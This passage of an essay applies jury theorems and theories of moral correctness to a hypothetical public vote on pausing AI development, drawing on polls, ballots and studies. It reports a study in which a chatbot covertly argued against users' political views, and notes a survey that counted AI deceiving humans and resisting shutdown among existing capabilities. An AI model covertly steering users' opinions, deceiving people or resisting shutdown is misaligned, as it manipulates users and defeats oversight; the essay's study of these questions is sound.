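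Constructivists and expressivists have some reason to prefer the answers people gave after the reminder, because ideal judges would not overlook the long-term future. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Yet even after the reminder, the British participants were evenly split and most of the Americans still disagreed with Parfit. More reflection might move them further, but we can't tell from the experiment where they would end up. Many people may not have a settled *w*, since when Schubert and colleagues asked another American group whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was close to the middle of the scale.

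In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should be society's highest priority. The median answer was 30 percent in the United States and 40 percent in China, while the median estimates of the risk were 5 and 15 percent. When asked about extinction alone, 63 percent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority. When another group ranked eight issues, reducing extinction risk came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

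In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues first asked half of them for their threshold for a risk to one city of a million people. This lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20 to 9.5 percent but hardly changed how people would divide resources between extinction and other problems. A short course in weighing probabilities against stakes did not change their priorities either. The threshold people state may therefore have little to do with what they would choose, even by their own values. An expressivist could regard the choices as better evidence of a person's attitudes than the stated threshold, while an error theorist would regard both only as evidence of how people think.

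### Voting on the facts and the values separately

Asking voters for their limit would still have the advantage of separating the moral part of the ballot from the factual part. Suppose the electorate divides into three equal groups.

| Share of voters | Estimate of the risk | Highest acceptable risk | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 10% | 1% | Pause |
| One third | 10% | 50% | Continue |
| One third | 0.5% | 1% | Continue |

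As with Dietrich and List's three experts, the pause loses two to one in a single vote but would win if people voted separately on whether the risk is high and whether a high risk is worth taking.

List, in *Collective Wisdom*, describes a real case of this kind from 1789, when the French Constituent Assembly had to decide whether to have two legislative chambers. Reactionaries thought two chambers would stabilise the regime but did not want it stabilised. Radicals wanted stability but thought two chambers would undermine it. Only the moderates wanted stability and expected two chambers to provide it. The groups were about equal in size, so the proposal lost, although a majority accepted each of the two claims that supported it.

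If both parts have correct answers, separate votes can be far more reliable than a single vote. When a pause is correct and 101 independent voters each have a 70 percent chance of judging each part correctly, a single vote will usually reject the pause, but separate votes will get both parts right more than 99 percent of the time. List shows that when both claims are true, a single vote in a large group will almost certainly give the wrong answer unless each voter's chance of judging each claim correctly is above about 71 percent.

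List adds that, on some accounts, the moral claim in the French case may have no independent truth value. The calculation then no longer applies, but separate votes can still help if correctness depends on each voter's own values. Suppose the risk is 10 percent. Pausing is then correct for the first and third groups, because both have a limit of 1 percent, but the third group votes against it because its estimate of the risk is too low. A single vote rejects pausing even though it is correct for two-thirds of voters, while separate votes choose it. If the risk is 0.5 percent, continuing is correct for everybody, but separate votes still lead to a pause. Separate votes therefore help in this example only if the majority is right about the risk.

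One way to improve those odds would be to have different people answer the two questions, which List calls a distributed procedure. Forecasters could estimate the risk while the whole electorate voted on how much risk to accept. The forecasters would need no special moral competence. The voters would not have to predict what AI will do, but they would still need to know what they stood to gain, since a limit on risk depends on *B* as well as *w*.

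Separate votes also give people a reason to misreport their views. A voter in the second group who wants training to continue could say that the risk is low, although she thinks it is 10 percent. If her whole group did this, the pause would fail. Whoever writes the moral question would also have considerable power, since Coleman and colleagues' participants halved the threshold they gave when they were first asked one question about a city.

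## What public votes and polls on the pace of AI can show (2023 to 2026)

Pollsters have asked Americans about pausing AI in many ways, and support has depended heavily on the wording. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, called in an open letter for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. In later surveys, 51 to 61 percent of Americans supported a pause, and the lowest figure came from a survey with more neutral wording. In September 2026, 68 percent supported a pause in one poll, while in another only 30 percent wanted AI companies to stop.

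### What the questions ask

Dietrich and Spiekermann's point about the British referendum, that "prefer", "better" and "should" make for different questions, applies to these polls too. In Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), 63 percent of adults said they believed that AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years. Pollsters also asked whether companies should have to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them. The first question is factual, but the word "safe" makes the second partly moral, as it does on the pause ballot.

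Other pollsters ask about pace. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) surveyed 2,140 adults and found that 64 percent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), the figures were 63 and 2 percent. "Too quickly" works like "better", since it implies that there is a right speed and that people could be wrong about it. But it does not specify a policy. An engineer might think AI is developing too quickly and still oppose a national pause because she expects foreign companies to carry on.

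*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), published four days before the November 2026 midterm elections, reported a survey of 1,000 registered voters by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette. The firm defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. Fifty-eight percent of voters opposed companies building it, and 61 percent believed that humans would keep little or no control over it. Anywhere from 19 to 58 percent could hold both views, so these totals don't show how much of the opposition rests on a factual belief about control. The word "oppose" also leaves open whether a voter dislikes the idea or judges that companies ought not to build it.

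Few of these questions specify what people would have to give up. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86 percent of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, but an off switch seems to require giving up almost nothing. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 percent also supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". This wording includes a slowdown but not its length, so someone who would accept a week's delay and someone who would accept ten years would both say yes.

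Some pollsters give respondents a reason for each option. Balara (2025) reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* that 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach to manage risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), 59 percent wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks and 25 percent wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. But someone who would accept at most a 1 percent risk of extinction and someone who would accept up to 30 percent could both choose caution. To estimate these limits, a pollster would have to state the risk, the benefits and the length of the delay.

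### Stopping and slowing down

The two polls from September 2026 differ mainly in the options they gave people. Quinnipiac University Poll asked adults to choose among four things AI companies could do. Thirty percent chose stopping development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent chose slowing down. Common Dreams reported a survey by Data for Progress, which asked more than 1,300 likely voters whether they supported a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would halt advanced AI development until a new federal body set safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Sixty-eight percent supported it and 25 percent opposed it.

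Leaving aside differences in who took part, both results could be accurate. If everyone who wanted to stop backed the bill, it would reach 68 percent with the support of about four-fifths of the people who wanted to slow down. On a yes-or-no ballot, those people have to choose between two options they did not pick when they had four.

Most people would probably choose slowing down over each of the other options. It would beat stopping by 70 to 30 if everyone who did not choose stopping preferred slowing down to stopping. It would also beat anything faster by at least 77 to 23 if the people who want to stop would rather slow down than carry on. Similarly, the headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. So even if the correct policy is whatever most people's values favour, a large majority for the pause ballot would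 show only that most voters chose a pause over the single alternative on offer, not that a pause is the correct policy.

Letting people rate each policy separately creates a different difficulty, because they can support policies that conflict. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 adults, nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. At least a third must have supported both, although development cannot continue slowly and stop at the same time. Among people who work on AI, 52 percent supported unrestricted development and at least as many supported heavily regulated development, so a few must have supported both. Perhaps people who supported conflicting policies meant that either would be better than the present situation. But to apply a jury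 theorem to a choice between two policies, we would need to know which one each person thinks is better.

### Better-informed respondents

Bryson Gillette also tested people with 16 questions about what AI can already do. Among the quarter who scored highest, 79 percent thought potential human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of the lowest-scoring 15 percent. Someone who favours a pause could take this as a sign that competent voters agree with them.

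People who described their own knowledge of AI as advanced or expert were unusually open to unrestricted development, which 46 percent of them supported. We would therefore get a different picture of informed opinion if we asked people how much they know instead of testing them. The test may also favour people who worry about AI, because it counted deceiving humans and resisting shutdown among the things AI can already do, and a person who simply suspected the worst would get those answers right. The test covers only facts about AI, not the moral part of the ballot.

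### Public buy-in as evidence or as consent

In October 2025 scientists, religious leaders, politicians and artists signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. They want the ban to last until scientists broadly agree that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full text.

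Public buy-in could serve as evidence on the moral question. Scientists would estimate how safe superintelligence is, and the public would judge whether the remaining risk is worth taking. This resembles List's distributed procedure, and it works only if the public is competent to make that moral judgment.

But the signatories seem to want consent. The institute complains in its announcement that companies are proceeding without "broad public consent", and refusing consent can count even when the refusal is mistaken. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even to save that person's life. If the public has a similar right to refuse superintelligence, defending that right does not require a jury theorem.

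The comparison is limited because a patient decides only about her own body. If 60 percent of Americans accepted the risk, their consent would not cover the other 40 percent, or people in other countries who might die in the same catastrophe. Asking for "strong" buy-in reduces this problem but does not remove it, since only unanimity would give every person a veto.

The difference between evidence and consent also matters when the public is poorly informed. A confused public has not consented, so the prohibition would stay. If public opinion is treated as evidence, though, a confused public's opinion counts for very little in either direction, and supporters of the prohibition would need another argument, most obviously that so much is at stake.

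Present opinion is less settled than the campaign's main figure suggests. In the Bryson Gillette survey, which the institute published, 64 percent were "not bought in" on superhuman AI. That figure combines 30 percent who thought nobody should ever develop it and 34 percent who would allow it once someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. If scientists reached the consensus that the statement asks for, the 34 percent could change sides, which would end the majority against development.

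The organisers also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush, according to their introduction, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Common knowledge of this opposition can change what people dare to do even if it provides no evidence about who is right.

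### A citizens' assembly for the whole world

Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, rely on a similar idea in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). They propose a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. They published the essay eleven days after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower improvement in AI models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed within hours. But Landemore and Tang argue that agreement among company leaders will not end the race, because the American and Chinese governments each fear that slowing down would give the other an advantage.

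They compare this to Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but any one of them can catch a hare alone. Everyone would rather share the stag, but a hunter who doubts that the others will cooperate will settle for a hare. Suppose that a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each of two rivals, that racing is worth 6 whatever the other does, and that slowing down alone is worth nothing. Each rival should slow down only if it is more than 60 percent confident that the other will.

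According to Landemore and Tang, the rivals need assurance, which requires verification and a witness that all sides find credible. An assembly could serve as that witness without any special insight into the right speed for AI, because the rivals would only have to believe its reports about their conduct.

The right speed does matter to another part of the argument. Outside evaluators need a limit against which to judge AI systems, and Landemore and Tang object that companies now define the limits themselves. An assembly that set the limit would have to answer the moral part of the pause ballot. For assurance, any limit would do if every side accepted it, much as it doesn't matter which side of the road people drive on. But to show that the assembly would choose a good limit, one would need an argument like Landemore's older one, that diverse groups make better decisions, and an account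 of what makes a limit good.

The comparison with a stag hunt also assumes that every side would gain from a shared slowdown. A government that would rather race even when its rival slows down faces a prisoner's dilemma instead, and it would keep racing even with proof that its rival had slowed down. Whether governments see the choice this way depends partly on how much they value a lead compared with a lower risk of extinction.

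A randomly chosen assembly would also serve as a sample of what people worldwide would think after the same preparation as its members. That is useful to anyone who thinks the majority's values should prevail, but, like Shapley and Grofman's standard, it gives a realist no reason to trust the result.

### The ballots on data centres

On 3 November 2026 some Americans cast binding votes on a related tradeoff. CNBC counted 41 local measures in ten states that would restrict data centres, and Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that voters opposed the centres almost everywhere. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) records one win for the industry, in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

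These motives fit the view that each vote tracks the voter's own interests. Residents have a fair idea of what they pay for electricity, and they can see whether a nearby river is low. But the same motives make the results poor evidence of what voters think about the pace of AI. A voter who worries about extinction and a voter who worries about her water bill would both vote against a data centre, and someone who wants faster AI might do so too if the site was next to her house. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) asks separately whether people would support new data centres "in your area" and whether the government has done too little to regulate AI, which 65 percent thought it had.

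Local majorities can also each be right about their own interests and together leave everyone worse off than if they had all voted the other way. Suppose ten towns each vote on one data centre. A centre costs every resident of its own town $100 a year and saves every resident of all ten towns $20 a year through cheaper services. Each town correctly votes no, since its residents would lose $80 a year from their own centre. Yet if all ten towns had voted yes, every resident would have gained $200 and paid $100, coming out $100 ahead each year. The opposite can happen when the harms spread, as they would with extinction. A town that would get the jobs and tax revenue from risky training, but bear only a tiny part of the danger, could serve its own interests by voting yes.

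The near-unanimity of the results gives moral realism little extra support. The 41 electorates were answering questions about different places, so one electorate's result did not test another's. Measures may also reach the ballot mainly where opponents are already strong.

### Majorities in different countries

Poll results from different countries are comparable only if respondents answered the same question. AP-NORC asked about the pace of AI "in the U.S.", so a Chinese majority that thought China's pace was about right would not contradict the American majority.

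Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked people in China and the United States about the risk of human extinction this century. Chinese participants tended to estimate a higher risk than Americans did, but also to set a higher threshold for making its prevention society's highest priority. In both countries the median threshold was 25 points above the median estimate of the risk. A pollster who asked only whether preventing extinction should be the highest priority now might get similar answers in both countries and miss that people disagreed about both how high the risk is and how high it must be to take priority.

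If national majorities disagreed about the moral part of the pause ballot, a realist would have to conclude that at least one was wrong, as Schamberger argues about parliaments. She could not tell which. Someone who thinks that the majority's values settle what is correct could hold that each majority was right in its own country, but a worldwide vote might then overrule one of them. Suppose that 60 percent of American voters favour a pause, 55 percent of Chinese voters oppose it, and China has four times as many voters. In a joint vote, the pause would get 48 percent and lose.

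As with parliaments, disagreement would not show that there is no right answer, and agreement would not show that the majorities were competent.

### One conversation with a chatbot

AI systems are becoming a shared influence on voters. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had 3,160 registered voters from three American states use a chatbot that the researchers had built. After four weeks, they gave some participants a version that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The rest kept the ordinary version for all eight weeks, and some of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

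Velez and colleagues counted support for a basic income of $1,500 a month as a yes vote and any other answer as a no. The open conversation moved the vote by 21 percentage points in the direction the chatbot argued. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by about 1 point, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. The main obstacle was a lack of opportunity, since 40 percent of people in the covert group never had a conversation in which basic income came up, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage this.

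Open conversations with a chatbot could easily decide a vote on a pause. Suppose a pause is correct and 60 percent of voters support it. If a chatbot talked to all these supporters and changed the minds of 21 percent of them, support would fall to 47 percent. This example may exaggerate the danger. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it, and they measured the effect immediately after the conversation. In a separate test about social media, about three-fifths of the original effect remained three weeks later.

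The chatbot moved people who had supported basic income away from it, and people who had opposed it toward it. If there is one correct answer, the same technique made one group more likely to be right and the other less likely, so an argument's persuasiveness was no guide to its truth. If correctness depends on each voter's own values, both groups might have moved closer to what their values favour, or both might have moved further away.

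Independence suffers too if many voters consult the same system. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with probability *r* and otherwise votes on her own judgment, with competence *p*. If the leader is wrong, the expected share of correct votes is $(1-r)p$, so a very large group can outvote the leader's mistake only if

$$r<1-\frac{1}{2p}$$

The limit is one voter in six with a competence of 0.6, and about 9 percent with 0.55. Above the limit, a huge electorate is only as reliable as its leader. According to AP-NORC, 10 percent of American adults had used AI or planned to use it to decide whom to vote for in the 2026 elections. If they all followed the same advice, that would be just enough to cancel the advantage of numbers in an electorate with competence 0.55. In reality they use several chatbots and may ignore what they read, and accurate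 evidence from a chatbot could raise their competence. But a defender of the majority would need to know what people had read about the pause in those chatbots' answers.

### A vote that is fair whether or not it is right

Someone could defend majority voting without claiming that the majority is right. Dietrich and Spiekermann contrast jury theorems with a purely procedural conception of democracy, on which the aim is to represent people's views fairly rather than to track the truth. On this view, a majority for a pause has authority because everyone had an equal say. That gives the losing side a reason to accept the decision without giving them a reason to change their minds.

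In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May published a proof that simple majority rule is the only rule for votes between two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets any single change of vote break a tie. The proof does not rely on voters being competent or on there being a correct answer, so an error theorist can accept it as readily as a realist.

The 2025 statement conflicts with May's second condition, which requires a voting rule to treat the two options alike. The statement calls for a prohibition that stays until there is strong public buy-in, so a bare majority could not lift it. Someone who relies only on fair procedure has no obvious reason to give the prohibition this advantage. To defend it, she would probably have to say that extinction is worse than delay, which is a moral claim about outcomes.

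Fairness also requires deciding who should vote, since a national referendum would give no say to foreigners, children or people not yet born. An opinion poll has no procedural authority, however large the majority, because the pollster chose a sample and nobody told the respondents that their answers would decide anything.

Open conversation with a chatbot is the greater threat for someone who wants voters to be right, since it moved 21 times as many votes. Someone who wants the vote to be fair would worry more about a company secretly steering its users, because that would wrong them even if it changed hardly any votes, whereas open argument is an ordinary part of a campaign.

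If the pause ballot became a real referendum and 60 percent voted for a pause, the winners could claim different things depending on what they think makes a vote correct.

| Reading | Strongest claim that 60% for a pause could support | Evidence still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | A pause is probably right, whatever anyone thinks of it | That voters are competent on both the factual and the moral part, and that their shared influences were not misleading |
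| Constructivism | A pause is probably what people would agree to under ideal conditions | Which conditions count as ideal, who takes part, and whether real voters tend to reach the same answer |
| Conventionalism | A pause probably fits the community's prevailing norms | That the norms already covered risks of this kind before the campaign began |
| Majoritarianism about correctness | A pause is probably correct by the values of most voters | That both sides judge their own values about equally well, and a moral argument that the majority's values should prevail |
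| Expressivism | Most voters would probably still favour a pause after learning and imagining more | That their attitudes would survive this, and would not diverge |
| Error theory | Most voters want a pause, and it would probably serve their aims | What a pause would actually do; no evidence could show that it is morally right |
| Purely procedural authority | The government should carry out a pause, even if it is a mistake | That everyone entitled to vote could do so freely and equally, and an argument about who is entitled |
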